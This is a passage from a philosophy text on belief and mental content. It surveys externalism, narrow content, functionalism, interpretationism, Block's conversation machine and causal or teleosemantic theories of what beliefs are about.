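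This is a good reason to treat "human" as a historical category, but a weaker reason to treat "belief" as one, which is what Millikan needs. Somebody who knew nothing of Swampman's origin would predict its behaviour as successfully as Davidson's by ascribing beliefs to it. Millikan would reply that these predictions rely on Swampman's resemblance to Davidson and not on any law that covers them both, but that may not worry someone who thinks of belief in terms of what it does.

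History matters in a less bizarre case than Swampman's. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, point out that if you were teleported to Twin Earth, your beliefs would still be about ordinary water, even if XYZ surrounded you. What those beliefs are about depends on your past rather than your present surroundings. But this case shows only that history helps to settle which content a belief has. One can accept this and still say that Swampman has beliefs.

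### Otto's notebook

In all these cases, the realiser of a belief could still be entirely inside the skull, while the surroundings or the past only help determine what the belief is about. Clark and Chalmers argue that part of the realiser can be outside the skull.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

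They then imagine Twin Otto, who is internally identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street, so internal duplicates again differ in belief. Unlike Oscar and his double, they also behave differently, since Twin Otto walks to the wrong street. Clark and Chalmers call their view active externalism because the external object affects what the person does now.

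The most common objection is that, until he looks, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could just as well say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. In both cases the extra belief complicates the explanation of the walk without improving it. This reply depends on Otto using his notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, so they stipulate that he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts what he finds. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted the information in the past. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark says that a book in his home library would not qualify, and neither would mobile access to Google, because people do not automatically believe what they find there.

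Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, to whom Clark is replying, object that ink marks, unlike brain states, have their meaning only by convention. Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. We would surely count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory, even though the words' meaning is conventional. Adams and Aizawa also point out that biological memory follows regularities that notebooks do not, such as people remembering the first and last items of a list best. Clark answers that the processes inside the brain may differ just as much from one another, and that a science can unify things that work by different mechanisms.

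The Martians seem to me a good answer about convention, but the point about regularities is harder to dismiss.

Otto counts as having the belief if "belief" is our word for whatever guides action in a certain way, but he may not if it turns out to name a particular kind of biological state. Clark and Chalmers say they are proposing how we ought to use the notion of belief, not reporting how people use it. They limit the proposal to standing beliefs and allow that experiences may be entirely internal.

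### Do wide beliefs cause behaviour?

The contents of Otto's notebook affect where he walks, but in the Twin Earth case the difference in liquid does not affect behaviour. Oscar and Twin Oscar reach for the jug in the same way, and each would do so whichever liquid was in it. If the difference between their beliefs does not affect how they move, it is hard to see how wide content could explain what they do.

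Davidson's view gives part of an answer. If a belief is an inner physical state, it can cause an arm to move however we describe the belief, so beliefs with wide content can be causes. But that content may not explain why they have their effects. Similarly, a genuine dollar bill can cause a vending machine to release a drink, but a perfect counterfeit would have worked just as well, so the bill's being genuine does not explain why the drink came out.

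In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) adds an example in which two people's beliefs have the same wide content but their behaviour differs. If his trousers catch fire while you are watching, you and he both believe that his trousers are on fire, but he may jump into a river while you just sit there.

A defender of wide content can point out that we often describe actions by what they are aimed at. Oscar is searching for water and Twin Oscar is searching for twin water, and wide content accounts for this difference. Chalmers follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in thinking that the connection between wide content and action is only conceptual. We count someone as searching for water only if a thought about water lies behind what they do, so the thought's wide content helps to classify the action but doesn't help to produce it. Chalmers agrees that a person's surroundings help to explain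 whether an action succeeds, and that the past helps to explain how the person came to be in their present state. But the immediate explanation of the twins' behaviour seems to lie in something they share.

### Two kinds of content

Defenders of narrow content think that what the twins share is a kind of content, but it is hard to say what this content represents. The truth of Oscar's thought depends on H₂O and the truth of Twin Oscar's on XYZ, so what they share may seem to have no truth conditions of its own. Chalmers answers that every thought has two sets of truth conditions, one for each of two ways of considering a possible world.

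To take a world as actual is to suppose that our own world turns out to be like it. For example, if it turns out that the liquid in our lakes is and always has been XYZ, then water is XYZ. A thought's epistemic content is the function that gives its truth value in each world taken as actual. A thought is true at a world in this sense if someone who accepted that the world was actual could infer the thought from that by a priori reasoning.

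We can also take a world as counterfactual. We then hold fixed that our lakes contain H₂O and ask what would have been the case if they had contained XYZ. If Kripke and Putnam are right, water would still have been H₂O, and the lakes would have contained something else. A thought's subjunctive content gives its truth values in worlds taken in this way. Oscar's thoughts come out as follows:

| Oscar's thought | Earth taken as actual | Twin Earth taken as actual | Twin Earth taken as counterfactual |
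|---|---|---|---|
| Water is wet | True | True | True |
| Water is H₂O | True | False | True |
| Water is XYZ | False | True | False |

"Water is wet" is true whether Twin Earth is actual or merely counterfactual, but for different reasons. If Twin Earth is actual, the thought is true because XYZ is wet, and if it is counterfactual, because H₂O would still have been wet. The truth values differ for a world with wet XYZ in its lakes where H₂O is a dry powder. "Water is wet" is true if that world is actual, but Oscar's thought is false there if the world is counterfactual.

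We can represent both kinds of content with one function. Let f(V, W) be the truth value of a thought in world W, on the assumption that V is the actual world. The epistemic content gives f(W, W) for each W, because it treats each world as actual in turn. The subjunctive content gives f(A, W), where A is the actual world. Putnam's two planets are in the same galaxy, and therefore in the same world, so Chalmers also has to mark each world taken as actual with a person and a time to specify which planet the thinker is on. He calls a world marked in this way a centred world.

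Twin Oscar's thoughts have the same values as Oscar's in the two columns where a planet is taken as actual. If he accepted that the lakes around him contained H₂O, he too would conclude that water was H₂O. In the last column, his values for "water is H₂O" and "water is XYZ" are the reverse of Oscar's, because the liquid he has been calling "water" is XYZ. So the twins' thoughts have the same epistemic content, which is narrow, but different subjunctive content, which is wide. The arthritis case is similar, because the man means to use "arthritis" as others do, and so in both situations his epistemic content picks out roughly whatever the people around him call "arthritis".

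Epistemic content also fits behaviour better. Oscar and Twin Oscar share it and act alike. If Chalmers's trousers are on fire, he thinks of them as his own and you think of them as someone else's, so the two of you act differently. Even a belief about something that doesn't exist can have epistemic content. For example, we can explain a child's agitation on Christmas Eve by saying she believes that Santa Claus will not fit down the chimney.

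Chalmers thinks that everyday reports of belief convey both kinds of content. For "Ralph believes that Clark Kent is muscular" to be true, Ralph's belief must be about the right man, and Ralph must think of that man in a suitable way, for instance as the reporter with glasses rather than the man in the cape. A report can therefore ascribe wide content and still explain what Ralph does.

The account does not naturalise narrow content, because it defines epistemic content by what a thinker could rationally conclude. Chalmers says reducing something like it to naturalistic terms would be a major project in itself.

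### The case against narrow content

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stephen Stich argued against theories on which two people have the same belief if their states would interact in the same ways with stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. He drew on people's informal reactions to examples. In one example, Tom has picked up a few facts about President Eisenhower, whom he knows only as "Ike". Dick, a Victorian, has picked up matching facts about a different politician with the same nickname. Both say that Ike was a politician who played golf a lot. Most people Stich asked were inclined to say that Tom and Dick had different beliefs, though some could see why one might call the beliefs the same.

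Another example concerns Mrs T, an elderly woman who had worked for Stich's family and was losing her memory. Near the end of her life she could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but she no longer knew what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was alive or dead. Suppose she had lost only memories, and her remaining belief would have interacted normally with the lost beliefs if they were restored. A narrow causal theory then implies that she still believed McKinley was assassinated, but nearly everyone Stich asked said she did not.

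He also found mismatches in the other direction. If a sighted person and a blind person are both told that there is a cat in the next room, we would normally say that they form the same belief, even though very different stimuli could lead each of them to it.

Stich warned that people's judgements about such cases shift with the wording of the question, and he did not want to rest his argument on them alone. Chalmers's account would also roughly predict the reactions to Tom and Dick, since the two men's beliefs share much of their epistemic content but differ in their subjunctive content. Mrs T's case counts against the idea that a belief keeps its content however many of the thinker's other beliefs disappear. It doesn't count against narrow content in general, because what she had lost was in her head.

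Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made a more ambitious attack in their 2018 book *Narrow Content*. They explain in *Précis of narrow content* (2020) that some kind of narrow content is trivially easy to find, since we could assign the same content to every thought. The interesting question is whether narrow content can serve any theoretical purpose, such as giving thoughts their truth conditions or explaining why we can know some of them a priori.

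They argue that narrow truth conditions cannot depend on the world alone, because two duplicates in one world can have matching thoughts of which only one is true. Letting them depend on the thinker as well does not help with Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats endlessly, so her matching thoughts at different times can differ in truth value. Adding the time does not help with Mirror Man, whose body and brain are perfectly symmetrical. He sees what looks like the same man on his left and on his right, and each half of his brain judges the figure on one side to be human. One figure is human and the other is a waxwork. The two thoughts match exactly, so they must have the same narrow content, yet one is true and the other false, even though they occur in the same person, at the same time and in the same world.

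Defenders of internalism have questioned what follows from this. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none refutes internalism. In *The nature of content*, Sawyer (2020) argues that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to separate indexical thoughts, such as "I am hungry", from other thoughts, and that many of their arguments are therefore irrelevant to whether content is narrow. In *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, Byrne (2020) also dislikes their framework, but thinks a more traditional one would strengthen the argument against internalism.

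Chalmers, in his review *Narrow Content*, concedes that Mirror Man defeats any account that uses only worlds, people and times, but denies that it shows that content depends on the environment. A symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy might see two matching people, only one of whom is being watched from outside the galaxy. If the thinker thinks "this person is being watched" about each of them, one thought is true and the other false, although everything within the galaxy matches. This does not show that what the thoughts mean depends on something outside the galaxy, because the thoughts are about two different people.

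Chalmers therefore lets a thought's content involve that very thought, or an accompanying experience. Mirror Man's thoughts might then have contents like "the cause of this thought is human", where "this thought" picks out a different thought each time. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such contents "quasi-narrow" and suspect that the notion is too permissive to be of much interest. They also raise a problem about the thought that Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular, which we seem to know a priori. If each use of the name in thought has a content involving that use, the two contents could differ, and the thought would no longer be trivial. Chalmers suggests tying the content instead to a type of mental name that both uses share.

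The revision makes it harder for Chalmers to explain why the twins act alike. If the content of Oscar's thought involves Oscar's own experiences or mental names, and the content of Twin Oscar's involves Twin Oscar's own, the two contents may have exactly the same form without being identical. Chalmers can still say that neither content depends on what is in the lakes, but he can no longer explain the twins' behaviour just by saying that they share a content. He has to say that matching contents lead to matching actions, and an opponent can ask why the matching internal states would not explain that by themselves.

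## Can belief be defined by its role in behaviour and reasoning?

Many philosophers think that what a belief leads someone to do, and how it combines with other states in reasoning, make it the belief it is. If they could define belief in this way without using any mental words, they would have naturalised it. Yet Oscar and Twin Oscar reach for the jug in the same way, although Oscar's beliefs are about H₂O and Twin Oscar's are about XYZ.

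### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Behaviourists tried to define each mental state by what someone in that state tends to do in given circumstances. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle compared such tendencies to brittleness. On his view, a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, not a hidden condition that makes it break. Similarly, saying that Maya believes it is raining would only mean things like that she will take an umbrella if she goes out.

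But she will take the umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Davidson's example of life on Mars showed that once a definition includes one mental condition of this kind, it always needs another. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, makes the same point about desires. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she knows it is a cone, not a tube of axle grease, and has no stronger desire, such as to lose weight.

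Putnam raised a different objection by imagining a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. We can also imagine people who behave exactly as if they were in pain but feel none. If both kinds of people are possible, no behavioural tendency is necessary or sufficient for pain.

Functionalists made two changes. They treat mental states as real inner causes of behaviour, which Ryle did not, and they define these states partly by their effects on one another. Block illustrates the second change with a simple machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s:

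| Current state | Input 1 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Output "Odd", go to S2 | Output "Even", stay in S1 |
| S2 | Output "Even", go to S1 | Output "Odd", stay in S2 |

We can explain what S1 and S2 are, each only by mentioning the other. But the table is not circular, because its inputs and outputs tie the two states to things we already understand.

### Defining a belief and a desire together

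Lewis showed how to apply this idea to the mind, using a technique from the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. Suppose that our whole theory of a creature's mind consists of three claims:

1. Drumming on the roof causes the belief that it is raining.
2. A cold wind causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief and the desire together cause the creature to pick up an umbrella, and neither does so alone.

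We now replace "the belief that it is raining" with the variable *b* and "the desire to stay dry" with *d*, and claim only that there are two such states:

∃b ∃d [drumming causes b & a cold wind causes d & b and d together cause umbrella-taking & neither does so alone]

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. If we shorten the part in square brackets to T(b, d), the definitions are:

x believes that it is raining ↔ ∃b ∃d [T(b, d) & x is in b]

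x desires to stay dry ↔ ∃b ∃d [T(b, d) & x is in d]

The desire still appears in the definition of the belief, but only as some state that a cold wind causes and that combines with *b* to produce umbrella-taking. Neither definition has a mental word on its right-hand side, so the definitions are not circular. David Armstrong, another functionalist, said that concepts that depend on each other in this way "must be introduced together or not at all". The definition also works if Maya enjoys getting wet. She is then in *b* but not in *d*, so she believes that it is raining but leaves the umbrella where it is.

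The miniature theory is too simple. An umbrella dispenser could have a microphone that closes one switch when it picks up drumming, a sensor that closes another in a cold wind, and a motor that pushes out an umbrella when both are closed. By the theory's definitions, this dispenser believes that it is raining. Functionalists would say that a serious theory must also cover inference, memory and many other beliefs and desires, and that no dispenser would satisfy it. Block agrees that a more complex theory would look less silly, but he thinks the main weakness would remain, because something could have all the right causes and effects and still not be in pain. That worry is stronger for pain than for belief. Maya still believes that it is raining while she talks on the phone about something else, and nothing obvious about how she feels makes this true.

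A theory of belief could not have a separate clause for each of the endlessly many things someone might believe. It would need general rules that connect what a state represents with evidence, desires and action. Theories of interpretation are attempts to supply such rules.

### From physical facts to Karl's beliefs

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what his particles are doing, what has happened to him and what causes what. We know nothing about his mind or his language, and must work out from the physical facts what he believes and desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts settle the facts about mind and meaning, and he uses the all-knowing observer only to dramatise that question.

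His answer is that people already share a rough theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. To have beliefs, desires and meanings is to have a system of them that more or less fits this theory. Lewis keeps specialist scientific findings out of it, because he thinks that including them would change the subject. He proposes six constraints:

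| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given his life so far |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move as he does |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes fit a convention of speaking truthfully in his language |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives his sentences their meanings |
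| Manifestation | He is normally disposed to say what he believes |
| Triangle | His attitudes are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis wants to spell out the Rationalization Principle with decision theory. Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of those available to him. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely he thinks that outcome is. Suppose that carrying an umbrella has a value of −1 for Maya and getting soaked has a value of −10, and let *p* be the probability she gives to rain. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −1, and leaving it has an expected utility of −10*p*. If she takes it, her *p* must be at least 0.1. But if getting soaked has a value of only −2, her *p* must be at least 0.5. So we can infer something about her belief from her action only if we also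 take her desires into account.

The Principle of Charity helps to separate them. Maya has heard drumming on the roof, and anyone who reasons from evidence roughly as we do would be fairly confident of rain. Lewis's version of the principle requires that some single method of reasoning would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Maya's evidence to roughly hers. Suppose the drumming came from the neighbour's hose, and we know it. Lewis's version still attributes to Maya the belief that it was raining, because we would have made the same mistake in her place. A version that attributed our own beliefs to her would have her believe that it was dry.

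Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using these two principles and all of Karl's behaviour, and then to work out what his sentences mean. A creature that never spoke could therefore still have beliefs. Lewis leaves open how far the constraints might permit rival interpretations. Karl's own view of what he believes plays no special part and is treated as one more belief for the theory to ascribe.

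### The interpreter's point of view

Davidson gives language a larger role. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that someone interpreting an unknown language cannot start with detailed knowledge of what its speakers believe, and so has to work out their beliefs and meanings together. Suppose a woman accepts the sentence "Es regnet" whenever rain is falling near her. We could take the sentence to mean that it is raining and take her to be right, or take it to mean that it is dry and take her to be wrong every time. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we interpret her as consistent and mostly right by our own standards. We need this principle because, if we allowed speakers to be wrong about everything, what they say and when they say it would give us no evidence about what they mean.

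Lewis thinks this method makes too little use of what people do when they are not speaking. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, raises the further difficulty that Davidson lets the interpreter know from the start which sentences a speaker holds true, but holding a sentence true is already an intentional state.

Daniel Dennett explains belief in terms of prediction. We could try to predict a chess computer's next move from its physics, which he calls taking the physical stance, or from its design, which he calls taking the design stance, but in practice the computer is too complicated for either. It is much easier to take the intentional stance and assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do what makes sense. Dennett claims that there is nothing more to being a true believer than "being a system whose behaviour is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy".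 On this view, the system believes whatever the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it.

Davidson and Dennett both make belief a third-person matter in a stronger sense than Lewis. Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could find out everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. Byrne sums up the idea the two share in a formula that he takes them to regard as true a priori:

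x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe to x the belief that p.

Philosophers often call this view interpretationism. It does not naturalise belief because, as Byrne points out, the interpreter must have beliefs about the subject. Lewis's account might naturalise belief, because his constraints would still determine what the subject believes without an observer.

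### Is belief a useful fiction?

People say that a chess computer wants to get its queen out early because this helps them predict its moves, but few think they are describing a real desire. If we ascribe beliefs to one another for the same reason, perhaps beliefs are a useful fiction too. Byrne finds hints of this view in Dennett's first paper on the subject, from 1971.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity has a definite location, which helps explain why the chair tips over, even though it is not one of the chair's parts. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, a point that is just as well defined but has no use.

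Dennett thinks that beliefs are useful because they pick out real patterns. According to *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, a pattern is real on his account because it allows us to compress data. His examples are pictures made by a program that prints alternating runs of ten dots and ten blanks, with random errors. If a picture has 900 positions, listing them one by one takes 900 bits. Alternatively, we could describe the stripes once and then list the errors. By a standard formula from information theory, if a fraction *p* of the positions are wrong, the list of errors takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is about 73 bits when 1% of the positions are wrong and 730 when 25% are. At 50% it is the full 900, and there is no longer any pattern to describe.

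"She thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry" is like the description of the stripes. It is far shorter than a list of Maya's particles and usually predicts what she will do, though it sometimes fails, as when she forgets her umbrella. Dennett also thinks that aliens who could predict every movement of every particle would miss something real if they never ascribed beliefs. They could calculate exactly how Maya's right arm would move but would not see that she would have used her left if her right hand had been full.

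This is a good answer to the charge that belief is a fiction, because not every set of ascriptions would compress Maya's behaviour. It is less clear how real it makes beliefs. Millhouse (2021) thinks that Dennett's commitment to realism is uncertain, and proposes a stricter test, on which a system really has a pattern if a short program could compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having it. A pattern in what Maya does also need not help cause what she does, just as the stripes do not make the program print anything.

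### Block's machine and Peacocke's puppet

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that would fake intelligence perfectly in any conversation without being intelligent. It is hard to see how anything could do this, though a good actor can fake a pain. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, so his example bears directly on belief.

Block's machine has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first consider every string of sentences that people could type in that time, and keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. To make the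 replies convincing, the programmers might write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

Nobody could build this machine. Using an estimate by the psychologist George Miller, Block supposes that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because behaviourists claim to say what it is to be intelligent, and one possible counterexample refutes such a claim.

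A behaviourist might object that the machine would run out of replies after an hour, whereas a person would not. Block replies that people die, and no human could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. If the behaviourist answers that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, they are appealing to mechanisms inside people, which behaviourists wanted to avoid.

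Another objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but once we learn how he does it, we stop giving him credit. So we already care how someone produces a performance, not just how good it is.

Christopher Peacocke's puppet raises a similar problem. As Byrne reports it, the puppet is a brainless human body controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores what a typical human would do given any history and any stimulation, so the body behaves exactly as a person would. Peacocke says it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

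The example is persuasive partly because we imagine Martians controlling the body, which Byrne thinks is misleading. If it mattered whether thinking beings controlled the body, an interpreter would first have to find out whether the Martians could think, and they might be puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets in turn. Distance does not seem to matter either. If Maya's living brain were on Mars and controlled her body by radio, she would presumably still believe things. Byrne suggests that we could shrink the computer and put it in the puppet's skull without changing our opinion of the case. The result would be a body that runs on a stored list of responses, which is very nearly a robot version of Block's machine.

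### What has to be inside a believer?

According to a pure form of interpretationism, what a creature believes depends only on its behaviour, its dispositions to behave and its surroundings. Byrne says that Dennett and Davidson both think an interpreter does not need to examine anyone's internal workings. A pure interpretationist should therefore accept that a robot version of Block's machine has beliefs, since the intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as it predicts ours. Dennett's appeal to real patterns does not help to exclude the robot, because its behaviour would contain the same patterns.

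The alternative is to add a condition on inner structure. Byrne says interpretationists can do this easily enough by letting the interpreter know about any inner facts that would disqualify a creature from having beliefs. Block likewise rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, and he thinks Martians who worked very differently from us could be just as intelligent.

Functionalists usually also require that something inside the creature play the role of each belief and desire. The miniature definition, for instance, requires two states, *b* and *d*, that together cause an action. In Block's machine, the conversation so far determines the machine's place in its list, which determines what it can print next. The machine does not seem to have one state that is its belief about the rain and another that is its desire to stay dry. So it is a counterexample to behaviourism and a problem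 for pure interpretationism, but it does not obviously refute functionalism.

Lewis moved further in this direction in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). He suggests that we should identify beliefs and desires with inner physical states, and interpret Karl's whole kind rather than Karl alone. His analogy is a model of pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. If a defect in one calculator gives this state unusual effects, the state still stores that number, because it does so in calculators of that model generally. In the same way, Karl could believe that he is a fool even if the belief does not have its usual effects in him. On this view, what Karl believes depends partly on how other people work, and Lewis admits that this goes against the feeling that Karl's mental states are his own affair.

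Other philosophers think we should accept that the machine has beliefs. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds that whether something has beliefs depends only on the relation between the inputs and outputs of its brain, or of whatever functions as its brain. He argues that brains evolved to think, that natural selection favoured them for the behaviour they produced, and that a brain affects behaviour only through its inputs and outputs. But evolution might have produced suitable behaviour by producing beliefs as inner states that lead to it, in which case beliefs would be distinct from the input-output pattern. Pelczar accepts that his opponents can say something like this, so he tries to show that none of the inner conditions they propose is necessary for belief.

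Pelczar's best argument is against the condition that a thinker must be efficient. Some hold that Block's machine is unintelligent because it searches an impossibly long list, an idea that Pelczar says Block attributes to Dennett. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded animals regulate their body temperature even though they use more energy to do so than cold-blooded ones. Perhaps the machine likewise thinks, but wastefully. Block also rejects the condition, partly because human thinking might also rely on methods that would become impossibly slow on longer problems.

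Pelczar is less convincing about the objection that someone wrote all the machine's responses in advance. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that, for this reason, its earlier states do not affect its later ones in the way that thinking requires. Pelczar imagines a demon who wrote down, before Pelczar was born, every way his brain might respond, and who consults these notes to move his brain from each state to the next. Pelczar would surely still have beliefs. But he would also still have a brain, with all its inner structure, and the demon would supply only the steps between its states. Block's machine has no comparable structure between the steps. If it answers that the pavements must be wet because it is raining, the only inference was the one the programmers made when they wrote the reply.

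The case for some inner condition therefore looks fairly strong, but nobody has said exactly what it should be. Block says his machine lacks "richness" of information processing, and wishes he could say more about what that is. A narrow condition would exclude his Martians, but a loose one might include the machine. The choice of condition will also affect what an interpretationist should say about language models.

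### Thinking about one's own thinking

Functionalists who include inner states in the definition of thought face a problem with thoughts about thinking. Bealer's *The Self-Consciousness Argument* begins with the principle that if someone is thinking something and is introspecting, she will think that she is thinking something. Any full theory of the mind should include this principle in some form.

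Functionalists have to replace "thinks" with a variable, just as the miniature definition replaced "the belief that it is raining" with *b*. Thinking relates a person to a proposition, so the variable R stands for a relation. They also have to replace "is introspecting", which becomes "has P", where P is a variable for a property. The principle becomes:

If x bears R to something and has P, then x bears R to the proposition that x bears R to something.

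The definition then says that x thinks q if and only if x bears to q some physical relation that fits the whole theory, including this clause. Let N be the relation that fits it in Maya's case, presumably one that involves her neurons, and let M be the physical property that takes the place of P. Now suppose that Maya is thinking that it is raining, and introspects:

1. Maya bears N to the proposition that it is raining.
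2. Because she is introspecting, she has M, so she also bears N to the proposition that she bears N to something.
3. By the definition, she thinks every proposition to which she bears N.
4. So she thinks that she bears N to something.

But Maya was thinking about thinking, and she may never have heard of N. The definition has made the realiser of her thought part of the thought's content.

Functionalists could accept this result and say that thinking about thinking is simply thinking about N. Bealer replies that a creature with a different realiser would then be thinking about something else when it reflected on its own thoughts. On this view, the creature and Maya could never agree that someone is thinking something, but clearly they could.

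They might instead refuse to replace the second "thinks" in the principle, on the grounds that it comes inside a description of what someone thinks. But the definition would then be circular, because it would still contain an undefined mental word. It doesn't help to suppose that Maya thinks in sentences of a language in her brain, one of whose symbols means thinking, because we would have to explain how the symbol gets this meaning. Bealer argues that the explanation will mention either thinking itself or the contents of all her inner sentences, including those that contain the symbol.

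Functionalists could perhaps define thinking in levels, beginning with a relation that covers only thoughts that are not about thinking, then adding another for thoughts about those, and so on. They could then define what it is for Maya to think that it is raining. But when she thinks that most people think many things, her thought is about thinking in general, not any particular level of it, and is itself one of the many things that people think.

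Bealer's own solution is to let R stand for mental relations as well as physical ones. Thinking itself can then fit the theory, and Maya's thought has the right content. He reports that Sydney Shoemaker, a prominent functionalist, responded to the argument by adopting definitions of this kind. Bealer concludes from such definitions that thinking is a basic feature of the world, and that the physical facts, together with logic and definitions, do not entail that anyone thinks. If he is right, functionalists cannot explain supervenience as Chalmers hoped, by analysing belief and showing that the physical facts satisfy the analysis.

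The argument seems to show that the standard definitions are wrong about conscious thoughts about thinking, but it is less clear that thinking must therefore be basic. We can pick someone out as the tallest person in the room, from a group that includes her, without implying that she is basic. But this description works only because she was already in the room, and functionalists hoped to build thinking out of its realisers without assuming that it was already there.

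Pure interpretationists do not have this problem. Their interpreter need not mention any realiser to ascribe to Maya the thought that she is thinking. But their formula does not reduce thought to anything physical either.

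## Can causes or biological functions settle what a belief is about?

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe drew attention to problems of this kind in 1977, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* he helped start the recent interest in explaining content by causes. If Maya's belief is about rain because of how it is connected with rain, we may be able to naturalise its content without relying on an interpreter. We could also explain why Oscar and Twin Oscar, whose inner states play the same roles, have beliefs about different liquids.

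On theories of this kind, an inner state gets its content from a physical relation to the surroundings. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, calls any such relation a "tracking relation". Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each proposed a different one. They all assume that thinking involves inner representations, such as patterns of firing in groups of neurons. Philosophers often name these representations in capitals, so RAIN is whatever representation occurs in Maya's brain when she thinks that rain is falling.

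### Rain or a hose

On the simplest causal theory, RAIN represents rain if and only if rain is always its cause. But the neighbour's hose once drummed on the roof and caused RAIN too, so the theory allows at most that RAIN represents rain or a hose. In that case, Maya was right when she heard the hose. Any other mistake would become true in the same way, because its cause would become part of the content. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the theory adds an unwanted "or" to the content of representations.

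Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, explains why a theory cannot account for false beliefs by describing only how a true representation is related to the world. A false belief and a stone both lack that relation, so the theory must also include a way to distinguish the belief from the stone, which does not represent anything.

A causal theory must also exclude causes that could produce RAIN without Maya making an ordinary mistake, such as a drug, an electrode or the question "What makes puddles?" When rain causes RAIN, it does so through sound waves and vibrations in Maya's eardrums, so the theory must explain why she is thinking about the weather and not her eardrums.

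Stampe suggested that only causes that operate in normal conditions count towards what a belief is about. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean twelve years of growth, provided bad weather never stopped the tree from growing a ring. This restriction excludes drugs and electrodes, but not the vibration of Maya's eardrums, which occurs in normal conditions. Fodor also asked why a representation that means rain in normal conditions should still mean rain in abnormal ones, as it must if Maya is to be mistaken there.

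### How learning could give a state a function

Dretske began with a strict notion of carrying information, which he called indication. If R is an event and C is a state of affairs, then, with certain background conditions held fixed:

R indicates C ↔ C obtains and P(C | R) = 1

P(C | R) is the probability of C given R. If one in a hundred bouts of drumming on Maya's roof came from a hose, the probability of rain given drumming would be 0.99, so the drumming would not indicate rain. It could indicate rain only if the background conditions included that there were no hoses.

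Indication cannot be the same as representation, because a representation can be false and nothing can indicate what is not the case. Dretske proposed that a representation has the function of indicating something. A smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the function of detecting smoke, although it no longer does so. But alarms get their functions from people's intentions, and a naturalistic theory needs functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions.

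Dretske thought that learning could give inner states their functions. Suppose a young bird has an inner state that indicates a ripe berry in front of it but has no particular effect on its movements. The bird pecks at random and gets a reward only when there is a berry. Gradually the state comes to cause pecking because it indicates berries, and indicating berries becomes its function. Stich explains that, for Dretske, a representation that shapes behaviour in this way is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". If the bird later pecks at a red bead, its inner state is misrepresenting the bead as a berry.

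This also gives wide content some role in explaining behaviour. The bird's present brain state explains why its head moves now, but the connection with berries explains why that brain state came to control the head.

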